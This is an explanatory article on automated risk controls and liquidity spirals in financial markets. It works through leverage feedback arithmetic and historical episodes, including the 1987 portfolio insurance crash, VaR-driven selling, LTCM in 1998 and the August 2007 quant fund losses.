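# Automated Risk Management in Financial Markets and the Danger of Liquidity Spirals

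## Liquidity, leverage and automated risk control

Automated risk management in financial markets is the use of software to control how much a bank, fund, exchange or clearing house stands to lose when prices move. The danger is that many of these systems, each designed to protect its owner, sell or stop buying at the same time. Their sales push prices down, which forces more sales, and this loop can run too fast for people to understand it or step in.

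Economists call such a loop a liquidity spiral. It is a form of endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another, rather than a shock from outside, such as a war. The risk becomes systemic if the trouble spreads until the financial system stops functioning. A one-line rule is enough to cause all of this, and most past episodes involved simple rules rather than artificial intelligence.

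### The order book

Most shares and futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now) trade through a limit order book, a list of all outstanding orders that the exchange's computer sorts by price and then by time of arrival. A trader who can wait posts a limit order, such as "buy 500 at $99.99", which stays in the book until somebody trades against it or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which the exchange fills immediately from the best-priced orders in the book. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price any seller is offering, and the spread is the gap between them. Depth is the quantity waiting at each price.

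Suppose the book for some share holds buy orders for 500 shares at $99.99, 500 at $99.98 and 1,000 at $99.95. A market order to sell 1,500 shares uses up the first two and half of the third, and the bid drops by four cents. Now suppose most buyers have cancelled, leaving 500 at $99.99, 500 at $99.50 and 1,000 at $98.00. The same order takes the bid down to $98.00, a fall of about 2%. The bid falls further because the book is thinner, not because the seller is more eager or the company is worth less.

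Market liquidity is how much of an asset people can trade quickly without moving its price much. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, measures the liquidity of US government bonds (Treasuries) by the bid-ask spread, order book depth and price impact, which is how far a given amount of trading moves the price.

Much of the depth comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the gap between the two prices. The gap can be tiny. A snapshot of Microsoft's order book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) has a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a gap of 0.7 cents per share. A market maker earning that little loses badly if the person on the other side of the trade knows something it does not, or if the price drops while it still holds what it has just bought. To protect itself,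 it can quote a wider gap, offer smaller amounts, or cancel its orders.

Liquidity tends to vanish when people most want it. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019) set out the reasoning in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*. After a burst of volatility, market makers suspect that somebody is trading on information they lack. If they think the trades carry enough of this information, no spread is wide enough for them to break even, so they withdraw. The thinner order book then makes the next price move larger, which looks like more evidence of hidden information.

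Fosset and colleagues looked for this pattern in futures on the EURO STOXX share index between September 2016 and April 2017, when the order book changed every 0.03 seconds on average. Strong price trends over roughly 15 minutes were followed by less new liquidity in the next minute. The correlation was modest, at about −0.3, but the effect of trends had the same sign in all four futures contracts they examined. They then built a simulated order book in which price swings trigger cancellations. The simulated book never empties if this reaction is below a critical strength, but a liquidity crisis is certain above it. Whether real markets are near that critical point is an open question. Automation also can't be the only cause of such crises, since the paper points out that US shares crashed in much the same way on May 28, 1962, when market makers were human.

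The visible order book also understates how many buyers exist. Bouchaud (2010) argues in *The endogenous dynamics of markets* that most liquidity is latent, meaning that people would trade at some price but have not posted an order. They may well post orders after a crash, though not necessarily in the first minute.

In April 2025, when the United States announced higher tariffs than investors expected, depth in the main S&P 500 futures contract fell by 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. CME Group, the exchange that runs the contract, objected to judging liquidity by depth alone. Its *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* reported that trading volume on April 7 was over 99% above its first-quarter average. Both figures can be right, because a rush of sellers raises volume whether or not they get decent prices, so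 high volume alone does not show that the market was liquid. Dyer and Fleming (2026), in *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025*, found that Treasury liquidity worsened markedly and then quickly improved once the government partly reversed the tariffs. The drop was about what past experience would predict for that much volatility, as Fleming (2025) reported in *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?*. Much the same happened in March 2026 during the conflict in the Middle East, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Order books normally thin out in volatile weeks and usually recover, and a spiral develops only if someone is forced to sell while they are thin.

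### Leverage, margin and clearing houses

Investors usually become forced sellers because they have borrowed. A fund's leverage is its assets divided by its equity, which is its assets minus its debt. A fund with assets of 100 and debt of 90 therefore has equity of 10 and leverage of 10. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, it loses 1, a tenth of its equity.

Lenders protect themselves against a fall in an asset's price by lending less than the full price. The trader covers the rest, called the margin, which serves as collateral for the position. If the price drops, or the lender decides the asset has become riskier, the lender makes a margin call for more collateral. A trader who cannot pay has to sell, or the lender sells for them.

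In futures and many other derivatives, a clearing house makes these demands. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side bears the risk that the other will default. It collects margin when a position opens, then transfers cash from losing positions to winning ones at least daily. If a member fails, the clearing house closes the member's positions and covers the loss first from that member's margin, then from other reserves, including a fund to which all members contribute. This arrangement stops one firm's failure from causing another's, but it also means that many traders face demands for cash on the same day when prices move sharply.

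Funding liquidity is how easily a trader can borrow, or keep borrowing, to hold a position, whereas market liquidity is a property of the asset. A fund can own bonds that sell in seconds and still find that its lenders want their money back. The two kinds of liquidity are connected because market makers and hedge funds rely on borrowed money to buy assets, and lenders ask for more margin on assets that have become volatile or hard to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* presents the standard formal model of how a decline in either can reduce the other. In *Contagious Margin Calls*, Foley, Kwan and colleagues (2021) found that increases in margin requirements of more than 300% during the COVID-19 shock led liquidity suppliers to withdraw from stock markets around the world.

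### One spiral, worked through

The fund with assets of 100 and debts of 90 might follow a fixed rule of keeping its leverage at 10. If prices then fall by 1%, it loses 1, which reduces its assets to 99 and its own money to 9. It still owes 90, so its leverage has risen to 11. With 9 of its own money, it can hold only 90 in assets under the rule, so it has to sell 9 and use the proceeds to repay debt.

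If the sale had no effect on the price, the matter would end there. But suppose that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling 9 units takes off another 0.45%, and on the remaining assets of 90 that is a loss of about 0.4. The rule turns every unit of loss into nine units of sales, so the next sale is about 3.6. (This ignores the slightly worse price the fund gets on the sale itself, which would add to the loss.)

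The general form follows from the same steps. Selling an amount *S* lowers the price by *S* times the price impact per unit. The loss to the fund is that fall times its remaining assets. The next sale is that loss times (leverage − 1). Dividing the next sale by *S* gives the feedback factor, the size of each round of forced sales relative to the round before:

feedback factor = (leverage − 1) × price impact per unit × assets

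The factor here is 9 × 0.0005 × 90, or about 0.4, so each round of sales is less than half the size of the last and the selling dies out. If the price impact triples, as it easily might when market makers pull their quotes, the factor rises to about 1.2, and at first each sale is at least as large as the one before.

| Round of sales | Price impact 0.05% per unit | Price impact 0.15% per unit |
|---|---|---|
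| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| All rounds, to the end | about 15 | about 58 |
| Total price fall, with the first 1% | about 1.7% | about 9% |

While the factor stays at one or above, the spiral does not die out by itself. In the right-hand column, it stops only because the fund's sales shrink the "assets" term enough to bring the factor back below one. By then, a 1% fall in price has cut the fund's holdings from 100 to about 35.

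The problem is worse when several funds hold the same asset. If ten identical funds hold it and the price impact is again 0.05%, every sale by one fund causes losses for all ten. The relevant assets are then 900 and the factor is about 4. No single fund could calculate this factor from its own books, because it knows its own leverage but can at best guess what the others hold.

Similar arithmetic applies when funds own many assets. *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (Forer, Budnick and colleagues, 2025) models many institutions with overlapping portfolios. A matrix replaces the feedback factor. It contains (leverage − 1) divided by the liquidity of the assets, multiplied by a term for who holds what. Its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly one round of trading can amplify itself in the next, and if this eigenvalue exceeds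 one, price swings grow without limit. In the model, spreading investments over more assets at first stabilizes the market because each asset has more money behind it, but beyond a certain point it destabilizes the market because the institutions end up owning the same assets.

A regulator, a lender or an internal risk department can impose the limit on a fund's leverage, as *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) notes. A fund could in principle meet the limit by raising new money from its owners, but *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014) assumes that it sells assets instead, because selling is much easier and faster, especially when risk is rising. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2007), which uses nearly the same balance sheet as the example above, found in US data from 1963 to 2006 that commercial banks behaved roughly as if they were holding leverage constant. Securities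 dealers raised their leverage as their assets grew and cut it as their assets shrank, so assuming a constant target understates how much they sell.

The same rule makes the fund buy when prices rise. If prices rise by 1%, it buys 9 more, which pushes prices up further and makes everybody's accounts look healthier. So while markets are calm, funds build up the positions they will have to sell when prices fall.

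In the model of *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds that do not borrow always buy when the market falls, because the asset is getting cheaper, and this dampens the fall. With enough leverage, the same funds sell instead. Debt matters more in this model than the trader's skill, whether the trader is a person or a program.

Hedge fund leverage in the United States was at record levels in the data used for *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 stability report. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites reports from market participants that hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields (a fall in the bonds' prices). Spillovers to other markets were limited.

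### What firms automate

"Automated risk management" covers at least seven tasks. Each makes sense for an individual firm but can worsen a market fall if enough firms do it at the same time.

| Task | What the software does | How it can feed a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Blocks or cuts holdings above a set size | Limits tied to measured risk shrink when prices swing |
| Stop-loss rules | Sells once a price or a loss reaches a preset level | Many sales cluster at the same levels |
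| Hedging | Takes an offsetting position, such as selling index futures against a share portfolio | Some hedges call for more selling as prices fall |
| Margin setting | Recalculates the collateral that traders must post | Demands for cash rise just as traders are losing it |
| Liquidation | Closes a client's positions when the collateral runs short | Sells at whatever price the book offers |
| Order execution | Splits a large order into small ones and times them | Keeps selling into a thin book unless it has a price limit |
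| Quote withdrawal | Cancels a market maker's orders when volatility or losses pass a limit | Removes buyers |

The software that performs these tasks ranges from a single line of code to systems that their owners cannot fully predict. One useful way to compare these programs is by how much of their behavior a person decided in advance.

A person specifies both the trigger and the action of a fixed rule, such as selling if the loss reaches 5% or keeping leverage at 10. Anyone who reads the rule can tell what it will do, but not what many copies of it will do together.

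In a statistical risk model, a person chooses the formula and the inputs come from market data. The best-known example is Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Many margin calculations work similarly. The output can change sharply overnight even if nobody changes the model, because the latest prices are added to the data.

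A learning system works out how to act from data or experience. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, as common in algorithmic trading. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning in China Commodity Market* (2022) presents a market maker for Chinese commodity futures trained this way. Its designers choose what to reward but don't write a rule for when it should stop quoting. Anand and colleagues put large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, in a separate category. An LLM produces a decision from the context in a written prompt and patterns learned in training.

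An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. It might read the news, decide to cut a position, pick the instrument to sell and send the orders. Most current agents are built on an LLM, but an LLM that only summarises a report for a human trader is not an agent.

In practice, firms layer these. An agent's order may pass through a conventional execution program and then hit a fixed position limit. This makes it hard to tell whether "AI" caused a bad day, and it means a firm can run a crude forced-sale rule beneath very advanced software.

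### Who steadies the market

Market makers are normally the first to supply liquidity, and on electronic markets software does nearly all their quoting. People set the risk limits, but the software cancels quotes without their involvement when those limits are reached. Dealers, the large banks and brokers that make markets in bonds, face a similar constraint. The Federal Reserve reported in May 2026 that dealers' value at risk (VaR) was below their internal limits, and judged this adequate for normal times. It added that VaR can rise rapidly when volatility does, so dealers may reach those limits during stress, when sellers most need them to buy.

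Exchanges match orders automatically, and their circuit breakers can pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. Many trading firms and exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a trading system's orders and stop it from sending more. A pause gives the latent buyers that Bouchaud describes time to appear, but it does not reduce a leveraged fund's debts.

Clearing houses use models to calculate margin and software to collect it. When a large member fails, people still do most of the work, which may include hedging the member's positions and auctioning them to other members.

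Investors without debts and central banks are the backstop for all of these. Such investors can buy when others must sell. A central bank can lend against assets that nobody else will accept as collateral, or replace the missing bids directly by buying the assets itself. It can create its own currency to do so and faces no margin calls in that currency. But people decide whether to step in, at what price and for whom, and they need hours at best to find out what is happening, while quotes can disappear in a fraction of a second.

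## 1987: Portfolio insurance and the October crash

A fund can become a forced seller without borrowing. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Some of the heaviest sellers were following portfolio insurance, the first automatic risk control to be widely sold. A computer used a fixed formula, not artificial intelligence, to calculate how much stock a client should hold at each price, and people decided how to carry out the sales.

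### A put option made by trading

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a set date. Somebody who owns a share worth 100 and a one-year put at 90 will have at least 90 at the end of the year, however far the share falls. Exchanges did not always list a put with the price and date that a large pension fund wanted, so portfolio insurance imitated one by adjusting a mixture of stock and cash as the price moved. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had shown in 1973 that this can produce the same payoff as an option. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, recalls running such programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette when the industry regarded them as the leading edge of innovation.

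With interest rates at zero, the formula for the number of shares to hold is:

shares held = N(d), where d = [ln(price ÷ floor) + ½σ²T] ÷ (σ√T)

Here σ is the share's yearly volatility, T is the time left in years, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. With a price of 100, a floor of 90, one year left and 20% volatility, d is about 0.63 and the program holds 0.73 of a share. If the price quickly drops to 90, d falls to 0.1 and the program cuts its holding to 0.54 of a share.

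| Share price | Shares held | Value of shares | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.87 | 95.2 | 16.5 | 111.6 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 73.5 | 30.1 | 103.6 |
| 90 | 0.54 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 97.2 |
| 80 | 0.31 | 25.0 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 8.7 | 82.1 | 90.8 |

(The table assumes that a full year remains at every price. The total at 100 is 103.6 because it includes the 3.6 that the put would cost.)

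A fall of 10% therefore makes the program sell about a quarter of its shares, and a fall of another 10 points makes it sell more. Real programs were similar. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that a typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% decline.

### October 14 to 20

By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stock, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. According to the Brady report, it had also helped push prices up before the crash, because pension funds that expected to be able to sell quickly put more money into stocks.

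Most portfolio insurers sold futures on the S&P 500 index rather than shares, since futures were faster and cheaper to trade. Index arbitrage spread their selling to the stock market. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the shares, which brought the two prices back together. They sent many of these sales through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system.

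The decline began on Wednesday, October 14, with news that the US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected and that members of a House committee had filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Portfolio insurers sold more each day until Monday, October 19.

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Share of identified futures sales, excluding market makers | Insurers' stock sales in New York |
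|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed, Oct 14 | −95 | $0.5bn | 14% | no figure |
| Thu, Oct 15 | −57 | $1.0bn | 19% | $0.3bn |
| Fri, Oct 16 | −108 | $2.1bn | 26% | $0.6bn |
| Mon, Oct 19 | −508 | $4.0bn | 43% | $1.7bn |
| Tue, Oct 20 | +102 | $2.8bn | 38% | $0.7bn |

The percentages slightly overstate the case that portfolio insurers drove the market, because the task force could identify the sellers behind only 65% to 78% of the futures volume. If all the unidentified sales on Monday came from other customers, the insurers' share that day was about 30%.

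By Friday's close, portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion, though their formulas had called for at least $12 billion of sales. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stock on Monday. Hedge funds and other active traders could estimate the sales still to come. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices after the insurers had finished.

On Monday morning, there were so many more sell orders than buy orders that many stocks did not open for the first hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, which made futures look far cheaper relative to shares than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares to profit from this gap, which was partly an illusion. One insured investor switched from selling futures to selling shares and sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each by about 2 p.m. DOT, the exchange's electronic order system,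 then became so slow that arbitrageurs pulled back. With arbitrageurs buying fewer futures, futures fell to 20 index points below the stock market. That gap frightened potential buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

The exchange's specialists, market makers obliged to keep trading orderly in particular stocks, bought about $486 million of stock that day. Together they could have bought at most $3 billion, while the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode. On Tuesday, 82% of specialists in a sample of 50 large stocks sold more than they bought.

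The crash nearly got worse on Tuesday. Two New York investment banks waited until late in the afternoon for about $1.5 billion that the futures clearing house owed them, and false rumors spread that the clearing house was failing. The Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with cash, but futures still fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted futures trading, which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is about the closest thing the crash offers to an experiment on the effect of insurers' selling, but the halt also removed the alarming futures price and left buyers with no cheaper alternative to shares. Prices recovered that afternoon after large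 companies announced that they would buy back their own stock.

### Why hidden selling does more damage

Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, described much of the danger in August, two months before the crash. If investors buy real puts, heavy demand raises the price of puts. From that price, everybody can infer that many people plan to sell after a fall, and traders with spare money can see that they could profit by being ready to buy. Portfolio insurance has no such price. Each client's plan to sell is stored in a computer, and nobody can see how much selling is planned in total.

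Grossman models this with three dates. At the first, some investors adopt portfolio insurance, while other traders decide how much money to keep free for buying shares that become temporarily cheap. News arrives at the second date and the insured investors trade. By the third, the price has returned to what the news justifies. The price swings more at the second date if more investors are insured, and less if more money has been set aside. Traders who know how many investors are insured set aside enough to absorb most of the sales. If they have to guess, they prepare for an average case. If nobody is insured half the time and most investors are insured the other half, the money set aside for an average case is wasted when nobody is insured and far too little when most are.

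Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, added that investors learn from prices. Somebody who sees a share fall by 5% doesn't know whether it has become cheap or whether the sellers have bad news. If most falls reflect news, it is reasonable not to buy, so few buyers appear when a portfolio insurer sells only because its formula requires it. Suppose a sale would lower the price by 1% if everybody knew that it carried no news, but investors take each 1% fall as evidence that the share is worth 0.8% less. The price then falls by another 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, for a total of 5%. The lower price also makes portfolio insurers sell more. In their model, prices can drop abruptly even when relatively few investors hedge in this way.

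Announcing a sale in advance avoids much of this, because buyers know that the seller has no secret information and have time to find the money. Kidder Peabody, a broker for the portfolio insurance firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, was already announcing some sales under the name "sunshine trading", though exchange rules against prearranged trades prevented it from announcing them fully. Grossman suggested that exchanges collect planned orders from investors who volunteered them and publish how much selling would follow at each lower price. He opposed compulsory disclosure because investors who had paid for research would lose the benefit of it.

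Some traders foresaw the insurers' sales in October 1987 and sold ahead of them. Publishing a schedule of sales, as proposed, could lead more traders to do the same. It would probably help only if it reached enough people with money to buy, early enough for them to compete with one another. In 1987, a few traders could guess at the sales, but neither they nor the potential buyers knew the total.

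### How much of the crash it explains

The simplest objection is that the insurers sold too little to have caused the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had co-founded the firm that bore their names, pointed out in 1988 that insurers' sales on October 19 amounted to 0.2% of the value of US stocks, and asked whether selling so little could lower the market by 20%. Under the conventional assumption that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, insurers' sales during the whole crash should have lowered prices by only about 0.6%.

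Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, dispute that assumption. Trading in the market as a whole runs so much faster than in a typical stock, they argue, that one day of it corresponds to about 225 days for the stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. Using price impacts measured in individual stocks from 2001 to 2005, they estimate that the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales lowered prices by about 17%, compared with an actual fall of 32%. Other choices of data bring the estimate down to 12%. The method is rough, since it also implies a 46% fall for the crash of 1929, when the market fell 25%. (Both sides had some stake in the matter: Kyle worked for the Brady task force.)

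The feedback factor depends heavily on the estimate of price impact. If insurers covered $60 billion and their formulas required selling 2% of it for each 1% fall in the market, they needed to sell about $1.2 billion per 1% fall. The conventional estimate of price impact then gives a feedback factor of about 0.05, too small for a significant spiral, while Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate gives about 1.5. Insurers actually sold only about $0.4 billion per 1% fall, which lowers the second figure to about 0.5. By selling less than their models required, they may have prevented a deeper fall.

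A second objection is that the crash was international, while portfolio insurance was largely an American product. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month. The US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency, and countries with computer-directed trading had smaller falls on average. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had followed world prices in earlier years.

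Markets also fell outside the United States, which is good evidence against any explanation that relies only on American trading rules. However, a country's usual response to world prices doesn't explain why world prices fell. Several Asian markets fell on Monday before New York opened, but New York had already had its largest one-day point loss to date on Friday. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui (1988), in *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, surveyed Japanese institutional investors and found that the drop in US prices had been foremost in their minds, though investors may not know what influenced their decisions. If selling in New York set off selling in Tokyo, a fall in a country without portfolio insurance doesn't rule out portfolio insurance as a cause.

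Robert Shiller also surveyed investors in the United States, and most of them blamed the psychology of other investors. That fits the insurance explanation, because buyers who fear what others will do stay away, and portfolio insurers then sell into a market without them. Another possible explanation is that stocks were too expensive. The Brady report says that valuations in August challenged historical precedent. But the news of October 14 seems far too small to justify a fall of nearly a third by itself, and nobody has identified a comparable shock on October 19.

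In the days after the crash, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering only a fifth to a third of its losses. If the insurers' sales had been the whole cause, prices should have returned to about where they started once the sales stopped. Portfolio insurance probably did not start the decline and may not explain most of it, but it very likely made October 19 and 20 much worse.

Grossman (1988), in *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, found no relation between the intensity of computerized basket trading and volatility in ten months of daily data. But that trading included many trades other than portfolio insurance, and a feedback loop that dies out on ordinary days would be hard to detect in such data.

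### Protection for one investor and for many

The product had worked in theory because its designers assumed that its own trades would not move market prices. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that the crash had undermined two conditions that every program depended on: low trading costs and prices that move without jumps. Most programs kept clients above their guaranteed minimum, but many did worse than expected. In the earlier example, the program starts with 0.73 of a share and 30.1 in cash. If the price jumps from 100 to 80 before the program can sell anything, the portfolio is worth 88.9, below the floor of 90.

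When many investors hold the same protection, their own sales can produce the jump. Grossman's model had implied that no insurer can guarantee a price above the one that results when all the insured investors sell together. The Brady report blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each investor planned as if they would be the only seller. It recommended coordinated trading halts, and exchanges introduced circuit breakers.

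Economists also began to take small amounts of selling more seriously. Leland had argued in 1988 that the insurers sold too little to matter, but his 1990 model with Gennotte showed how selling on that scale might still matter. Jacobs, a persistent critic of portfolio insurance, concluded more broadly that a strategy requiring heavy selling after a fall can threaten the market if it becomes popular. This also applies to some later products that must sell to rebalance when prices drop.

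## 1996–2009: Shared risk models and the fund losses of August 2007

Investors could choose whether to buy portfolio insurance. During the 1990s, banks and their regulators adopted a broader automatic control, based on statistical models rather than AI. It lowers the limit on what its users may hold when prices swing more, so it can also make them sell into a falling market.

### How VaR became a standard

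A bank with a 99% one-day Value at Risk (VaR) of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR reduces thousands of positions in shares, bonds and currencies to one amount of money, so managers can compare risk across trading desks and set limits on it.

In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published its in-house method, RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document with free data on the volatility and correlation of about twenty markets. Firms had few common standards at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001).

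Bank supervisors had meanwhile proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, and the banks asked to use their own models instead. Supervisors from twelve countries agreed, and the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) summarizes the terms. Each day, a bank using its own model had to calculate a 99% VaR over ten trading days, from at least one year of data. It then had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) records that the United States made such models compulsory for banks with significant market risk.

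Many banks complained that multiplying by three was excessive. The Basle Committee replied that models could understate risk, for example because large price moves are more common than the usual statistics imply and because volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. It added that a short window of historical data gives a very low measure of risk if it falls in a calm period, while a long window reacts slowly when conditions change. The Committee's list of weaknesses did not include the possibility that banks acting on their models would themselves move prices.

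### How a risk limit changes prices

Take a trading desk with a one-day 99% VaR limit of $23.3 million. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so:

VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × position

At a daily volatility of 1%, the limit permits a position of $1 billion. If measured volatility rises to 2%, the maximum position falls to $500 million and the desk has to sell half its holding, even if its traders think the asset is cheap and its lenders have asked for nothing.

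The 1996 capital rule was less likely than firms' internal limits to cause sudden sales. It required about $221 million of capital for the $1 billion position, but because it used a 60-day average, the requirement would have taken 60 business days to double after volatility doubled.

How fast measured volatility rises depends on how the program weights its data. One popular method gives recent days more weight. For example, a program might calculate squared volatility each day by adding 6% of the latest squared return to 94% of its previous estimate. If measured volatility is 1% and the price then falls by 5% in a day, measured volatility rises to 1.56%. A program that weighted the last 250 days equally would raise it to only about 1.05%.

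Suppose that ten firms use the faster program, each with a $1 billion position and the same fixed limit, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers the next day's price by 2%. The market falls 5% on bad news, and no further news arrives.

| Day | Price change | Measured volatility | Largest position allowed per firm | Sales by all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | 1.56% | $640m | $3.1bn |
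| 2 | −6.2% | 2.14% | $466m | $1.3bn |
| 3 | −2.7% | 2.18% | $459m | none |

The price ends 13.3% lower. If only one firm had followed the rule, its sales would have lowered the price by another 0.6% and then stopped. With ten firms, about half the rise in measured volatility comes from their own sales, but each firm's software treats it as information about the asset.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, compare this kind of feedback to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge. When the bridge moved slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance. The adjustments brought them into step with one another and made the bridge sway more.

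In their formal model, financial institutions care only about expected profit, but each must keep its VaR no larger than its capital. Other investors buy more of an asset as its price falls. The institutions choose their positions based on the volatility they expect, and their trading helps determine actual volatility. In equilibrium, expected and actual volatility must match. Since the institutions are indifferent to risk, any apparent drop in their willingness to take it comes from the VaR limits.

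When institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and volatility is lower than outside events alone would make it. As losses use up their capital, the limits tighten and the institutions start selling when prices fall, which pushes volatility well above what outside events alone would cause. Unrelated assets also begin to fall together because the same institutions are selling them. The 1996 rules let banks report a lower VaR if their shares, bonds, currencies and commodities did not usually fall at the same time, so the diversification behind that lower figure could fail just when banks needed it.

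Danielsson and colleagues simulated prices with and without these institutions, and prices rose further and then crashed harder when the institutions were present. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits, because it removes the institutions altogether. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) isolated this effect by comparing simulated markets with and without a VaR constraint, and found that the constraint made prices lower on average and more volatile. All of these results come from models, and the 2013 chapter used illustrative parameters rather than estimates from data.

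### Why calm markets can be dangerous

The same formula lets firms buy more in calm markets. If daily volatility falls to 0.5%, the desk with the $23.3 million limit can hold $2 billion. Its reported VaR is still $23.3 million, so a manager or regulator who looked only at VaR would not see that the position had doubled. If all ten firms had grown to $2 billion in this way, the same 5% fall would have required $11.4 billion of sales in the first round instead of $3.1 billion.

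In the model of Danielsson and colleagues, leverage equals one divided by VaR per dollar of assets, so leverage is highest when measured risk is lowest. The institutions' purchases also steady the market, which lowers measured risk again and permits more purchases. Large losses become more likely, but recent prices do not show it. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described a closely related result, which they called the "volatility paradox". When outside shocks become smaller, firms borrow more, so endogenous risk does not disappear.

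Risk models therefore tend to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that assuming firms' own trades don't affect risk may be fairly harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days. The system's survival depends on the remaining days, which are too rare to provide much data. Danielsson and colleagues counted fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international market turmoil in about fifty years, each with different causes.

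Low volatility sometimes means that the world has become safer, but it can also mean that leveraged buyers are temporarily absorbing every shock. Nobody can tell which from prices alone, without knowing how much the buyers have borrowed and what they all own.

### LTCM, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes, estimated that in severe stress lenders would raise the margin on top-rated commercial mortgage bonds from 2% to 10%, according to Brunnermeier and Pedersen. Ten dollars of the fund's own money would then support $100 of bonds instead of $500. To protect itself, LTCM negotiated margins that stayed fixed for several weeks on many of its loans.

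On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on its government bonds, and investors around the world moved money into the safest assets. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) and similar funds held positions that lost money when riskier bonds fell relative to safer ones. LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 alone. The similar funds faced higher margin requirements, and as they sold, the value of LTCM's positions fell. Fourteen banks took over LTCM in September.

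The direct losses from Russia's default were tiny compared with the value of US stocks and bonds. LTCM's loan terms protected it from sudden demands by its own lenders, but it could not stop other funds' lenders from forcing those funds to sell the same assets.

### August 2007

A similar sequence occurred in the stock market nine years later, in the summer of 2007, as losses on US subprime mortgages spread through credit markets. During the week of August 6, several hedge funds that owned no mortgages and chose their shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history. Press reports put month-to-date losses at 5% to 30% for some of the most consistently profitable of these funds. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution.

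Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market should then roughly cancel out.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day, it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better:

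weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

The strategy earns money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse, much as a market maker does by buying from impatient sellers. It loses money when moves continue for several days, as they do when someone sells off a large portfolio. The formula is fixed and a person could apply it by hand, but applying it to more than 3,600 stocks a day requires a computer.

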